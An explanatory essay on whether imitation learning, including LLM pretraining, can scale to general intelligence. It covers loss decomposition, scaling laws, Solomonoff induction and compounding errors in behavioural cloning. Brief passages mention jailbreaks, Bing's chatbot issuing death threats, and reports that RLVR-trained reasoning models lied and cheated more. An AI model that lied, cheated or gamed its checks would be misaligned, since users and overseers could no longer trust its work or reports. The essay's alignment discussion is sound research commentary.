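# Can imitation learning scale to artificial general intelligence?

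## What imitation learning is and what the disagreement is about

Imitation learning refers to machine-learning methods that train a system to produce the outputs a demonstrator, usually a human, would produce in the same situation. Engineers use it to teach robots and self-driving cars. The first stage of training large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is also a form of imitation learning, because the models learn to predict text that people wrote. Researchers disagree about whether imitation learning can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some think it could do so on its own, some think it must be supplemented with other training, and some expect AGI to come from a different kind of learning. Much of the argument takes place in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

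### From a recorded driver to a language model

Suppose an engineer wants a car to stay in its lane. She mounts a camera behind the windscreen and records the image and the steering angle twenty times a second while an experienced driver drives for ten hours. This gives her 720,000 pairs of a situation (the image) and an action (the steering angle). She then trains a neural network to predict the action from the situation. Given an image of a road that bends left, the untrained network might output 3 degrees to the right when the driver steered 12 degrees to the left. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the output slightly closer to the driver's angle. After many such corrections, the network predicts the driver's steering well, including on new images that resemble the recorded ones.

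So far the network only predicts steering angles. To make it drive, the engineer connects its output to a motor that turns the steering wheel. The camera takes a picture, the network predicts the angle the human would have chosen, and the motor turns the wheel to that angle.

In symbols, the network assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each situation $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise

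$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

over the $N$ recorded pairs. The sum grows whenever the network gave a low probability to what the driver actually did. It has no term for staying on the road or reaching the destination, so if the driver cuts corners, a perfectly trained network cuts them too. This is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning: supervised learning on recorded pairs of situation and action.

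The same formula applies to a language model, with a stretch of text in place of the picture and the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in place of the steering angle. A page from a plumbing forum yields hundreds of training pairs, one per token. In each pair, the situation is the text before the token, and the action is the token the writer typed. After training, a program runs the network to get probabilities for the next token, draws a token from them, adds it to the text and repeats. If the text so far is a question about a dripping tap, the program produces the sort of reply that follows such questions on plumbing forums.

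Using predictions as behavior is a choice, and an unusual one for a predictor. A weather model's forecast of rain, for example, doesn't cause rain. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior", and he stresses how unlike a human brain this is. When a person predicts the next word in a friend's sentence, they predict a sound. Saying the word takes motor commands to the larynx, and no simple rule converts the sound into those commands. The engineer would have the same problem if she had dashcam footage but no steering record. Her network could learn to predict the next picture, but somebody would still have to work out which turn of the wheel produces it. Text avoids this problem because reading and writing use the same symbols.

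A language model's demonstrators are the many people who wrote its training text, and that text is a skewed record of how people behave. Byrnes notes that much of it is fiction or data dumps. A network also doesn't always extend what it has learned the way a person would. His examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced. He still thinks imitation is the right place to start when explaining where LLMs get their abilities.

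### Which stages of training count as imitation

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. If training stops there, the model is a pure imitation learner, meaning a system whose weights come from an imitation objective alone. Few people outside research use base models. The familiar chatbots have all gone through post-training, which includes every later stage of training.

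Some post-training is still imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers, often written by people, and train the model to reproduce them just as it reproduced forum posts. The research organisation FAR.AI groups supervised fine-tuning with behavioural cloning in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Byrnes uses the term slightly more narrowly. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he applies "imitative learning" only to pretraining. It is safer to classify each stage by what its training signal rewards. If the signal rewards matching the demonstrator, the stage is imitation, whatever it is called.

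Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a different training signal, a reward that scores the results of the system's actions. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely and the others less likely. The lane-keeping car could learn this way without recordings of a driver. The engineer would give it a point for every second in the lane, deduct a hundred points for leaving it, and train it in a simulator. Because only the score counts, the car might end up steering like a human or in a way no human ever has.

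In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then use RL to push the LLM towards answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF isn't imitation, because the raters judge answers instead of demonstrating them, but developers usually keep the LLM close to its pretrained state.

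In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check determines the reward. For example, a unit test (a small program that checks whether other code behaves correctly) tests the model's code, or a script compares the model's answer with the known one. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person would have reached the answer the same way. RLVR is therefore further from imitation than RLHF, but when applied to an LLM it still depends on imitation, because the model making the attempts learned to write by copying people.

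### How much AGI has to do

People define "AGI" in very different ways, and a good part of the disagreement depends on the definition. Here it means a system that can do what humans and human societies do intellectually, including inventing new fields without outside help. This follows Byrnes, whose benchmark is that humans invented language, science and technology when there was nobody to copy them from.

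*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) illustrates the standard with an imagined datacentre full of geniuses, shut off from the world for the equivalent of a hundred years with only a virtual environment to live in. Anyone who then opened it would expect to find new sciences and new schools of philosophy. A population of AIs that produced nothing comparable would not be AGI in this sense.

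No single person would pass that test. The imagined optimist in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* raises roughly this objection, saying that people mostly do things others have done before, and even a world expert goes only one small step further. Byrnes answers that humans collectively, over time, get very far beyond where they started. The fair comparison is therefore between a society of people and many AI copies working together. That is reasonable, since developers can run many copies of one model, but it makes the test demanding.

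"Yes" is much easier to defend under a weaker definition of AGI, such as AI that can do most of the jobs people do now. People already know how to do those jobs and could write down or demonstrate most of the work, so an imitator would seldom have to go beyond what its training data covers. Some readers will feel that current models already count as AGI. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) asks such readers to substitute "autonomous AI" or "innovative AI" wherever he writes AGI, which avoids arguing over the word without changing the substance of the dispute.

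### Three claims that sound alike

Arguments about whether "LLMs can get to AGI" tend to run together three different claims:

1. The pure claim: a pure imitation learner can reach AGI.
2. The foundation claim: a system that owes most of its ability to imitation can reach AGI after further training.
3. The replacement claim: AGI will come from a method in which imitation plays little part.

The pure and foundation claims are about what is possible, while the replacement claim is a forecast, so somebody could accept that a good enough imitator would be an AGI and still expect another method to get there sooner. Refuting the pure claim is also easily mistaken for refuting the foundation claim. An argument that base models can't reach AGI doesn't settle whether they could after a great deal of RL, which the models that laboratories sell have had.

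In his post on continual learning, Byrnes defends a narrow thesis about what imitation can copy, and he warns readers not to conclude from it that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence. A commenter noted that he still wrote "LLMs" throughout, and asked whether he meant only base models or also models trained with RL. Byrnes conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy" and had jumped between several things he believes.

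The word "most" makes the foundation claim vague too. Byrnes credits the capabilities of LLMs almost entirely to pretraining. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that RL makes up a growing share of training, so papers that play down its role may soon be out of date. In the same discussion, Byrnes argues that if a group of LLMs somehow kept learning for centuries, the influence of pretraining would shrink until nearly everything came from whatever process decided which new ideas to keep. Two people could agree about how such a system worked and still disagree about whether it supported the foundation claim or the replacement claim.

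### Who holds which view

Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, comes closest to defending the pure claim. He sees no barrier in principle to a system that trains only by imitation and copies people accurately enough to keep learning as they do, though he thinks this will require better algorithms than today's.

What the large AI laboratories build suggests that many of their researchers back the foundation claim. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a critic of the approach, describes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* a supply chain of companies that make RL environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

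Byrnes, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, expects the replacement claim to come true, because he thinks an imitator can't copy the process by which people keep learning. He allows that someone could instead modify LLMs so heavily that imitation stops being their main source of ability, but he considers this less likely.

Ruthenis, also an alignment researcher, wrote in March 2025 that he expected none of the known ways of improving AI, including RL on LLMs, to be enough for AGI. His view fits the replacement claim only loosely, since he thought the missing piece might be a completely new approach or just "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". He was writing about the models of early 2025, and he said that AI solving mathematics might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

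Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, works outside alignment research. He doubts that LLMs are a route to AGI because he thinks an intelligent system has to learn from its own experience.

### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers want to know how a future AGI will behave, but they can only experiment on today's systems. Whether their results carry over depends on how similar the two are. If the pure claim is right, AGI could come from the same kind of training that produces base models now, and findings about base models would apply to it fairly directly. That would also be good news for safety if *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) is correct. If the foundation claim is right, the findings apply only to the extent that further training preserves what they describe. If the replacement claim is right, many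 of the findings are about a different kind of system from the one that would become AGI.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) is one of the strongest statements of the last of these positions. Ruthenis argued that the classic worries about AGI extrapolate from humans, who model the world and plot to get what they want, while the reassuring experiments were done on LLMs. Because AGI and LLMs are both called "AI", it is easy to apply conclusions about one to the other. He compared studying LLMs to learn about AGI with studying the hand-written bots in shooting games from around 2000 to learn what algorithms an LLM runs. By the same argument, an AGI need not share an LLM's weaknesses.

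One commenter called "nearly no data" overstated. The commenter thought researchers could still learn something about AGI from careful experiments on current models, for instance with "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a dangerous trait so that it can be studied. The commenter added that AIs no smarter than people might automate human research, which would make the safety of those weaker systems very important in its own right. Ruthenis granted that his title might not have been the most accurate and kept a more modest and much more defensible claim, that there is little evidence that current networks capture everything that would go on in an AGI's thinking.

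The problem of carrying evidence over from one system to another has already come up within LLMs. In 2025 Byrnes pointed to reports from heavy users that the newer "reasoning" models, which were trained with RLVR, lied and cheated much more than the previous generation. If those reports were right, a researcher who had judged LLMs by the earlier chatbots would have been too optimistic about the reasoning models.

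## Why predicting people well might require general intelligence

The best argument that imitation learning alone can scale to general intelligence starts from the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Text records people diagnosing faults, planning journeys and proving theorems, so a model that predicted it perfectly would have to get all of that right too. Few people dispute this, but they disagree about whether real training gets anywhere near the accuracy at which the argument applies.

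### What a perfect score would take

The loss that pretraining minimises, which engineers call the cross-entropy, has two parts. Let $p(a \mid s)$ be the true probability that people continue the text $s$ with the token $a$. Over a very large amount of text, the average loss per token approaches

$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(a \mid s)\right]}_{\text{entropy of human text}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\right]}_{\text{divergence}}$$

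where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over text that people write. The two $p$ terms cancel, which leaves the original loss. The entropy measures how unpredictable people are, and nothing about the network can change it. The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's. With logarithms to base 2, both come out in bits.

Suppose half the people on a plumbing forum answer the question "Did that fix the drip?" with "yes" and half with "no". The entropy of that token is one bit. A model that gives each answer 50% probability has an average loss of one bit, the lowest possible. A model that gives "yes" 90% probability has a loss of 0.15 bits when the answer is "yes" and 3.3 bits when it is "no". Its average loss is 1.74 bits, which is the one bit of entropy plus 0.74 bits of divergence.

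The divergence in any given context is never negative, so a good match in one context can't cancel a bad match in another. The average reaches zero only if the model's probabilities equal people's after every stretch of text that people might write, including when what comes next is the last line of a proof or a mechanic's diagnosis. A model that writes fluent prose but guesses at the proofs will therefore still have an average divergence above zero.

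The $p$ in this formula describes how people write in general, not the particular documents in the training set. A big enough network could push its loss on those documents close to zero by memorising them, and learn little else. Researchers therefore measure the loss on text outside the training set.

Nobody knows how low that loss can go. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted curves made of a constant plus a shrinking term to models of images, video and mathematics. They took the constant as an estimate of the data's entropy, which is the lowest average loss possible. They couldn't get a meaningful estimate for language, even from the largest models of the time. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can determine how much of the loss on a single word was unavoidable without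 asking humans.

### The scaling hypothesis

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. In response, Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued that intelligence might be simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale. In its strong form, the hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will appear, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so much data.

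The essay describes what a model learns as its loss falls. Before learning anything about English, the model needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to around 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3, and at about 2 the model's sentences start to make sense.

From there, each improvement in the model's loss is smaller and requires learning something harder. Branwen gives the example of a sentence saying that Janelle ate ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that didn't understand gendered pronouns would have to guess between "he" and "she", which would add one bit to its loss over the 73-character sentence, or about 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it hardly affects the loss. Calling a character alive and then,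 ten sentences later, dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Branwen's slogan for this is "the last bits are deepest", meaning that after a model has learned the easy patterns, it can only improve by learning what the text is about.

Branwen argues that a network has reason to memorise sums at first, for example, because it can store tens of thousands of them in the space that a general method for addition would take up. But every new sum takes more space to memorise. With enough text, the general method, which stays the same size, becomes the simplest way to predict the data, and training may then switch to it quite suddenly.

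Henighan and colleagues found some evidence that small differences in loss can matter a great deal. They trained models to generate images, and past a certain size the loss levelled off near its lowest possible value. They then fine-tuned the same models to recognise what was in a picture. Recognition kept improving smoothly with size, well into the range where the generative loss had almost stopped falling. Their result for mathematics is less encouraging. Larger models did better on problems harder than those in the training data only to the extent that they did better on ordinary problems.

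Branwen also notes that humans who play the same guessing game need about 0.7 bits per character, and he estimated that the models of 2020 needed more than 0.4 bits above that. He asks how anyone could say a model didn't understand if it predicted every string as well as a person could. His argument requires the model to match people on every string, but the loss is an average. A model that reasons worse than people do could still match the human average because it has memorized more names, dates and stock phrases than any one person. The loss could also fall below 0.7 bits, because people predict each other imperfectly.

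### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

A common objection is that a model trained to copy people can at best equal them. Patel raised it in 2023 with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who disagreed. Sutskever said that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand the reality that led to it. What people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, which he said can be worked out from their text. He argued that one could then ask the model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do, and that even if no such person exists, it could extrapolate from people who do. Earlier that year, in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he had similarly said that a network trained to accurately predict the next word learns a world model.

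When Patel asked where the extra insight would come from, Sutskever answered, "From the data of regular people," and said he thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". This is a guess about how networks generalise. A low loss doesn't guarantee it, because the training text contains nothing written by the imaginary sage, so training never tests the extrapolation. Researchers have built imitators that beat the players they learned from, but only under particular conditions. Sutskever also said in the interview that AGI would quite likely not be prediction alone, and would probably combine it with other ideas from the past.

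Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, made a more precise argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. To write the entry "7387, 83, 89", someone picks 83 and 89 and multiplies them. Anyone predicting the entry from left to right sees 7387 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With primes hundreds of digits long, writing the entry is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to predict the primes.

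Ordinary text has the same asymmetry. Scientists write their results section after looking at the results, while a model has to predict them from the description of the experiment. A doctor copies a blood count from a laboratory slip, but a model that has only the earlier notes must infer it from the symptoms. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* also uses doctors' notes to argue that the model isn't limited to the abilities of the smartest writers. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake someone will make takes detailed knowledge of them. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a person so well that she makes that person's errors, which doesn't mean she is equally prone to error herself.

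The objective therefore keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level, and the list of primes shows how far beyond. Once the product appears in the text, only one pair of primes fits, so the entropy of those tokens is close to zero and the formula counts nearly all of the model's loss on them as divergence. A model with zero divergence would have to factor enormous numbers without outside tools. Perfect prediction would thus require general intelligence and much more, but no real model will achieve it. The pure claim depends on which abilities a model picks up as its predictions improve, and in what order.

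Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about how much his post established. One reviewer accused him of arguing that GPTs have a prediction *task* but claiming, in the title and last line, that GPTs *are* predictors. The reviewer also rejected the claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human", because the task of being human isn't capped at human ability either, and smarter people do better at it. Another commenter accepted the conclusion but called the step from task to difficulty invalid. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was only describing which way the loss pushes a model that has reached roughly human ability. He is right on that reading, and his critics mostly agreed.

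### What the objective rewards and what training finds

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) warns against confusing an AI's training objective with what the trained network learns. It argues that humans are predictors of the next sensation in the same sense that AIs are next-token predictors. The essay directs this argument at people who think that prediction can't produce thought. The same distinction also counts against optimists, because an objective can reward an ability that the trained network never acquires.

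A calculation makes the gap clearer. Suppose some token has 1,000 equally likely values as far as a guesser can tell, but anyone who works through the preceding text can derive it. It might be the answer to a three-digit sum buried in a story about a shop. Guessing costs $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, and deriving the answer costs nothing. If one token in 10,000 is like this, the whole gain from learning to reason is

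$$\frac{10 \text{ bits}}{10{,}000 \text{ tokens}} = 0.001 \text{ bits per token}.$$

Suppose the model that guesses has a loss of 3.000 bits per token, and an otherwise identical model that reasons has a loss of 2.999. The two would look the same on a chart of training progress. But on a hundred of these sums, the first would probably get none right while the second would get them all right.

A large difference in ability can therefore produce only a tiny difference in loss, as Branwen says. For the same reason, training may never produce the ability. The network would lower its average loss by exactly as much if it cut a tenth of a bit from the loss on one token in every hundred, for instance by learning more football scores or the standard wording of privacy policies. Web text offers an enormous number of such improvements.

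The derivable token would occur 100 million times in a trillion tokens of training text, so there is a signal to learn from. But gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, makes small changes that each reduce the loss a little. It can build up the ability to do a derivation in stages if partial progress improves the prediction. For example, a half-finished derivation that narrows the candidates from 1,000 to 100 saves 3.3 bits. If the derivation has seven steps and the first six don't improve the prediction without the seventh, gradient descent has little to guide it. Published text makes this harder by leaving out most of the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky notes that people spend hours or days polishing what they write, while a model gets one pass through its layers to predict each token. He offered this as a sign of how demanding the task is, but it is equally a reason to expect networks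 to fail at parts of it.

Branwen raised many of these doubts himself. He called the argument from prediction "logically impeccable" but admitted that it had never convinced him on its own, because it felt like a magic trick. Reaching intelligence through prediction might take more text than exists, networks many orders of magnitude too large to build, or a different architecture. Or a model might absorb facts forever without learning to think. GPT-3 changed his mind because it gained new abilities from an affordable increase in scale.

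*larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, grants that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2 but denies that the next affordable increase in scale must bring a comparable gain. It suggests that most of what people mean by AGI may lie in the last fraction of loss above the entropy of text, a difference so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to tell it from noise. The loss curve can't settle this, because it doesn't show which abilities a model would gain by reducing the remaining loss. Testing abilities directly is more informative, but only about existing models.

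### Prediction without limits on computing

It helps to ask what would happen if computing power were unlimited. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, predicts a sequence by weighing all computable hypotheses about what produced it. Each hypothesis is a program. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so shorter programs count for more, and the method discards a program as soon as its output conflicts with the text so far. The total weight behind a text $x$, and the prediction that $a$ comes next, are

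$$M(x) = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(q)}, \qquad M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

where $U(q)$ is the output of $q$ on a universal computer, one that can run any program.

Suppose some program $K$ bits long could compute the probabilities with which people produce text. Solomonoff proved that the expected divergence of his method's predictions from those probabilities, summed over every symbol it ever predicts, is then at most $K$ bits. In the example above, each failure to derive the answer adds about 10 bits. On average, then, the method can fail to derive such answers at most about $K/10$ times, however much text it reads and however rare such tokens are.

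The pure claim holds for this ideal imitator, provided that people and the world they write about are computable. After seeing enough human text, it would predict mathematicians by effectively doing their mathematics. Given the early records of a society of geniuses in a sealed datacentre, it would continue them with the new sciences that society would found. So the goal of prediction does not itself rule out general intelligence.

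We can conclude much less from the proof about anything engineers can build. $K$ is finite but may be larger than all the text in the world, in which case the guarantee would never take effect. Running the method exactly would take infinite time. A trained network is limited to what its architecture can represent and what gradient descent happens to find, which is why Byrnes thinks a result about Solomonoff induction doesn't carry over to transformers, the networks inside LLMs.

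Researchers disagree about how closely LLMs approximate Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs. Larger networks came closer to Solomonoff induction, and training on this output slightly improved accuracy on other tasks. The researchers suggest that LLMs' ability to generalise from the text in their context windows may be a sign that they roughly approximate it too.

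Wan and Mei go further in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), offering a theorem that the predictions of a sufficiently trained LLM match Solomonoff's up to a factor that cancels out. But their derivation calculates the length of the program for a text from the LLM's own probabilities, so it assumes some of the agreement from the start. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposing view. On either view, we need experiments to find out what an actual network learns from a given amount of text.

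### How much text there is and what more of it buys

Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that "at some point the data will run out". By November 2025, after leaving OpenAI and starting the company SSI, he thought that point was close enough to change what researchers should do. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on more data and computing power to improve results. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he said AI was returning to an age of research.

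He allowed that pretraining might still improve, and had heard that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of it with its Gemini models. He also repeated reports that companies now used more computing power for RL than for pretraining. If so, later gains in commercial models are weak evidence about pretraining, because those models have been heavily trained with both.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains why a shortage of text matters even to a company with money for larger networks. It writes the loss of a network with $N$ parameters (another word for weights), trained on $D$ tokens, as

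$$\mathcal{L}(N, D) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$$

where $E$ is the entropy and the other letters are constants. Suppose that limited size accounts for 0.02 bits of the loss and limited data for 0.20. Even an infinitely large network would then save only 0.02 bits. When data is the bottleneck, extra parameters buy almost nothing.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains why the data term shrinks so slowly. Words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated, and in a small sample random noise hides the correlation. If the correlation falls with distance $n$ as $n^{-b}$, and the noise falls with the number of training tokens $P$ as $1/\sqrt{P}$, a model can only use words up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2b)}$. With $b = 1$, for example, looking ten times further back takes a hundred times as much text.

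They measured the rates of decay in short stories and Wikipedia articles, and used them to predict how quickly models trained on each would improve. The predictions matched the results well. The experiments were small, so the result may not extend to models trained on most of the web. If it does, the links that hold a long argument together will be among the last things a model learns from text, and among those that need the most training.

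A slowing loss curve can hide continued improvement. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the usual formula predicts. The paper splits the loss into three components and tracks them across 32 models, the largest about 100,000 times the size of the smallest. Only one component, "error-entropy", falls steadily as models grow. It also makes up a shrinking share of the total, so the total loss can flatten while error-entropy keeps falling at the same rate.

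Sutskever's main complaint in 2025 was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows far less, but understands it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make. He didn't think evolution could explain all of this difference, because people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and their ancestors needed neither. He took human learning as proof that a better way of learning exists. If he is right, there may already be enough text for general intelligence, but we lack a method that learns as much from it as a person would.

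## How errors grow when an imitator acts on its own

Developers measure a model's loss on text that people wrote, so each prediction starts from a human's words, however bad the previous prediction was. When a model writes its own text, it continues from its own mistakes. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the model will stay on track for ten thousand tokens. Engineers ran into this problem with robots and cars long before chatbots.

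### How a car drifts out of its lane

The driver in the lane-keeping example spent ten hours near the middle of the lane, so hardly any of the 720,000 pictures show the view from half a metre too far left. Suppose the network steers slightly wrong and the car moves ten centimetres to the left. The next picture looks a little less like the recordings, so the network's next steering angle is less reliable. Another error takes the car to thirty centimetres, where even fewer of the recorded pictures are similar. By the time the car reaches the line, the network has almost no relevant examples to rely on, because the driver never had to steer back from there.

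Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, say 1 for every step spent outside the lane. In the situations the demonstrator gets into, the imitator chooses a different action with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, on average. Its expected total cost $J$ over $T$ steps then satisfies

$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + \varepsilon T^2.$$

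If a mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most $\varepsilon T$. The additional factor of $T$ arises because one mistake can add cost at every later step. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can reach 10, compared with at most 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

Some problems reach this worst case. Suppose the imitator has a 10% chance of getting the first step wrong and makes no errors after that, so its error rate averages 0.001 over 100 steps. If a wrong first step puts the car in a ditch, the car incurs a cost of 1 at each of the 100 steps, and the expected cost is 10. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the steps and any error puts the car in the ditch, the expected cost is about 5.

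Errors can also grow this way in text. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. The program errs once in a thousand predictions when it is given the correct previous symbol, but it makes an expected 4.7 mistakes in 100 symbols when it is given its own previous output.

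### Asking the driver to correct the learner

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The engineer trains the network on the driver's recordings as before, then lets it steer and saves the pictures it encounters. The driver labels each picture with the steering angle he would have chosen. The engineer adds these labeled pictures to the dataset, retrains the network and repeats the process. After some rounds the dataset includes many views from the edge of the lane, each with the steering that would bring the car back.

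With enough rounds, the best of the resulting networks satisfies

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + u\,T\varepsilon + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a term that doesn't grow with $T$, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. On a wide, empty road $u$ is small. Beside a cliff it can be close to $T$, because even the best driver can't undo the fall, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than the old one.

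If we set $u = 1$ and leave out the constant term, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ give an extra cost of 0.1 instead of 10. This comparison slightly favors DAgger, because its $\varepsilon$ is an error rate over the situations that the learners visit, and it may be harder to train a network to reach 0.001 there than when it only has to copy a driver who stays in the middle of the lane. In practice, Ross and colleagues got better results with DAgger than with earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

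A driver can review the situations an imitator steered into and say what they would have done, but pretraining has no equivalent step. It would require the people who wrote the training text to say how they would have continued the model's own flawed drafts. Developers can pay people to correct some drafts, but not trillions of tokens of them.

### Why tokens are more forgiving than steering angles

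*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning from recordings can do much better on long tasks than the quadratic bound suggests, provided that training minimises the log loss, which is the loss used for language models. The paper analyses the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run, instead of the error rate per step. Until the first departure, both have been in the same situations, so the demonstrator's recordings are enough to estimate this probability without knowing how the imitator behaves in unfamiliar situations.

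Suppose the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected reward that the imitator loses is at most

$$\frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that training selects from. The length of a run doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 1,400 recorded drives keep the expected loss below a tenth of $R$, whether each drive lasts a minute or a day.

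This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's bound. In the ditch example, the chance of a departure is 10% and a departure adds at most 100 to the loss, so the expected loss is again 10. Ross and Bagnell bound the harm that a given error rate can do, while Foster and colleagues study how many recordings it takes to make a departure unlikely, and find that longer runs needn't require more of them. If every step can earn a point, $R$ and the loss grow with the length of the run, but only linearly.

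The result has conditions that matter for language models. The network must use the same weights at every step, as transformers do, because otherwise $|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the run. One of the candidate policies must also match the demonstrator exactly, or the error can again depend on length. People don't always write the same thing in the same situation, and for demonstrators who act partly at random, the bound on the loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the worst case, when every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the length.

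In the experiments, the imitators of a simulated walking figure and of a player of the Atari game Beamrider did no worse, relative to the demonstrator, on longer runs. Imitators that had to close brackets in the right order did worse as the sequences got longer, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the more complex network that longer sequences require. Every demonstrator was a neural network, and its imitator had the same architecture, so an exact match was possible. Nobody knows whether any transformer could match a human writer exactly.

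Steering angles are harder because a network can almost never match them exactly. If the driver steers 12 degrees and the network comes within a hundredth of a degree of that, it has still, strictly speaking, departed from him at the first step. The probability of a departure is then 1, which makes the bound useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved how bad this can get. They constructed control problems that look harmless, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both with the demonstrator in control and with nobody in control. They considered imitators that choose each action from the current state alone, deterministically, and with no abrupt changes between similar states. For any method of training such an imitator on $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps, at least one of these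 problems gives it an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is an error that a good method can achieve on the demonstrator's own states, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the imitator's action can vary with the state. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200, but the second term caps the total.

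The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. For example, suppose two cars steer differently, and each has an expert driver who would keep it steady but would make the other car swerve more and more. If there are too few demonstrations to reveal which car the learner has, an imitator that follows them closely will amplify small errors in at least one of the cars. Leaving the wheel alone would be safe in both, but would imitate the experts poorly. In the researchers' simulation, doing nothing and even acting at random led to larger errors at first, but to smaller errors than every trained imitator by the end.

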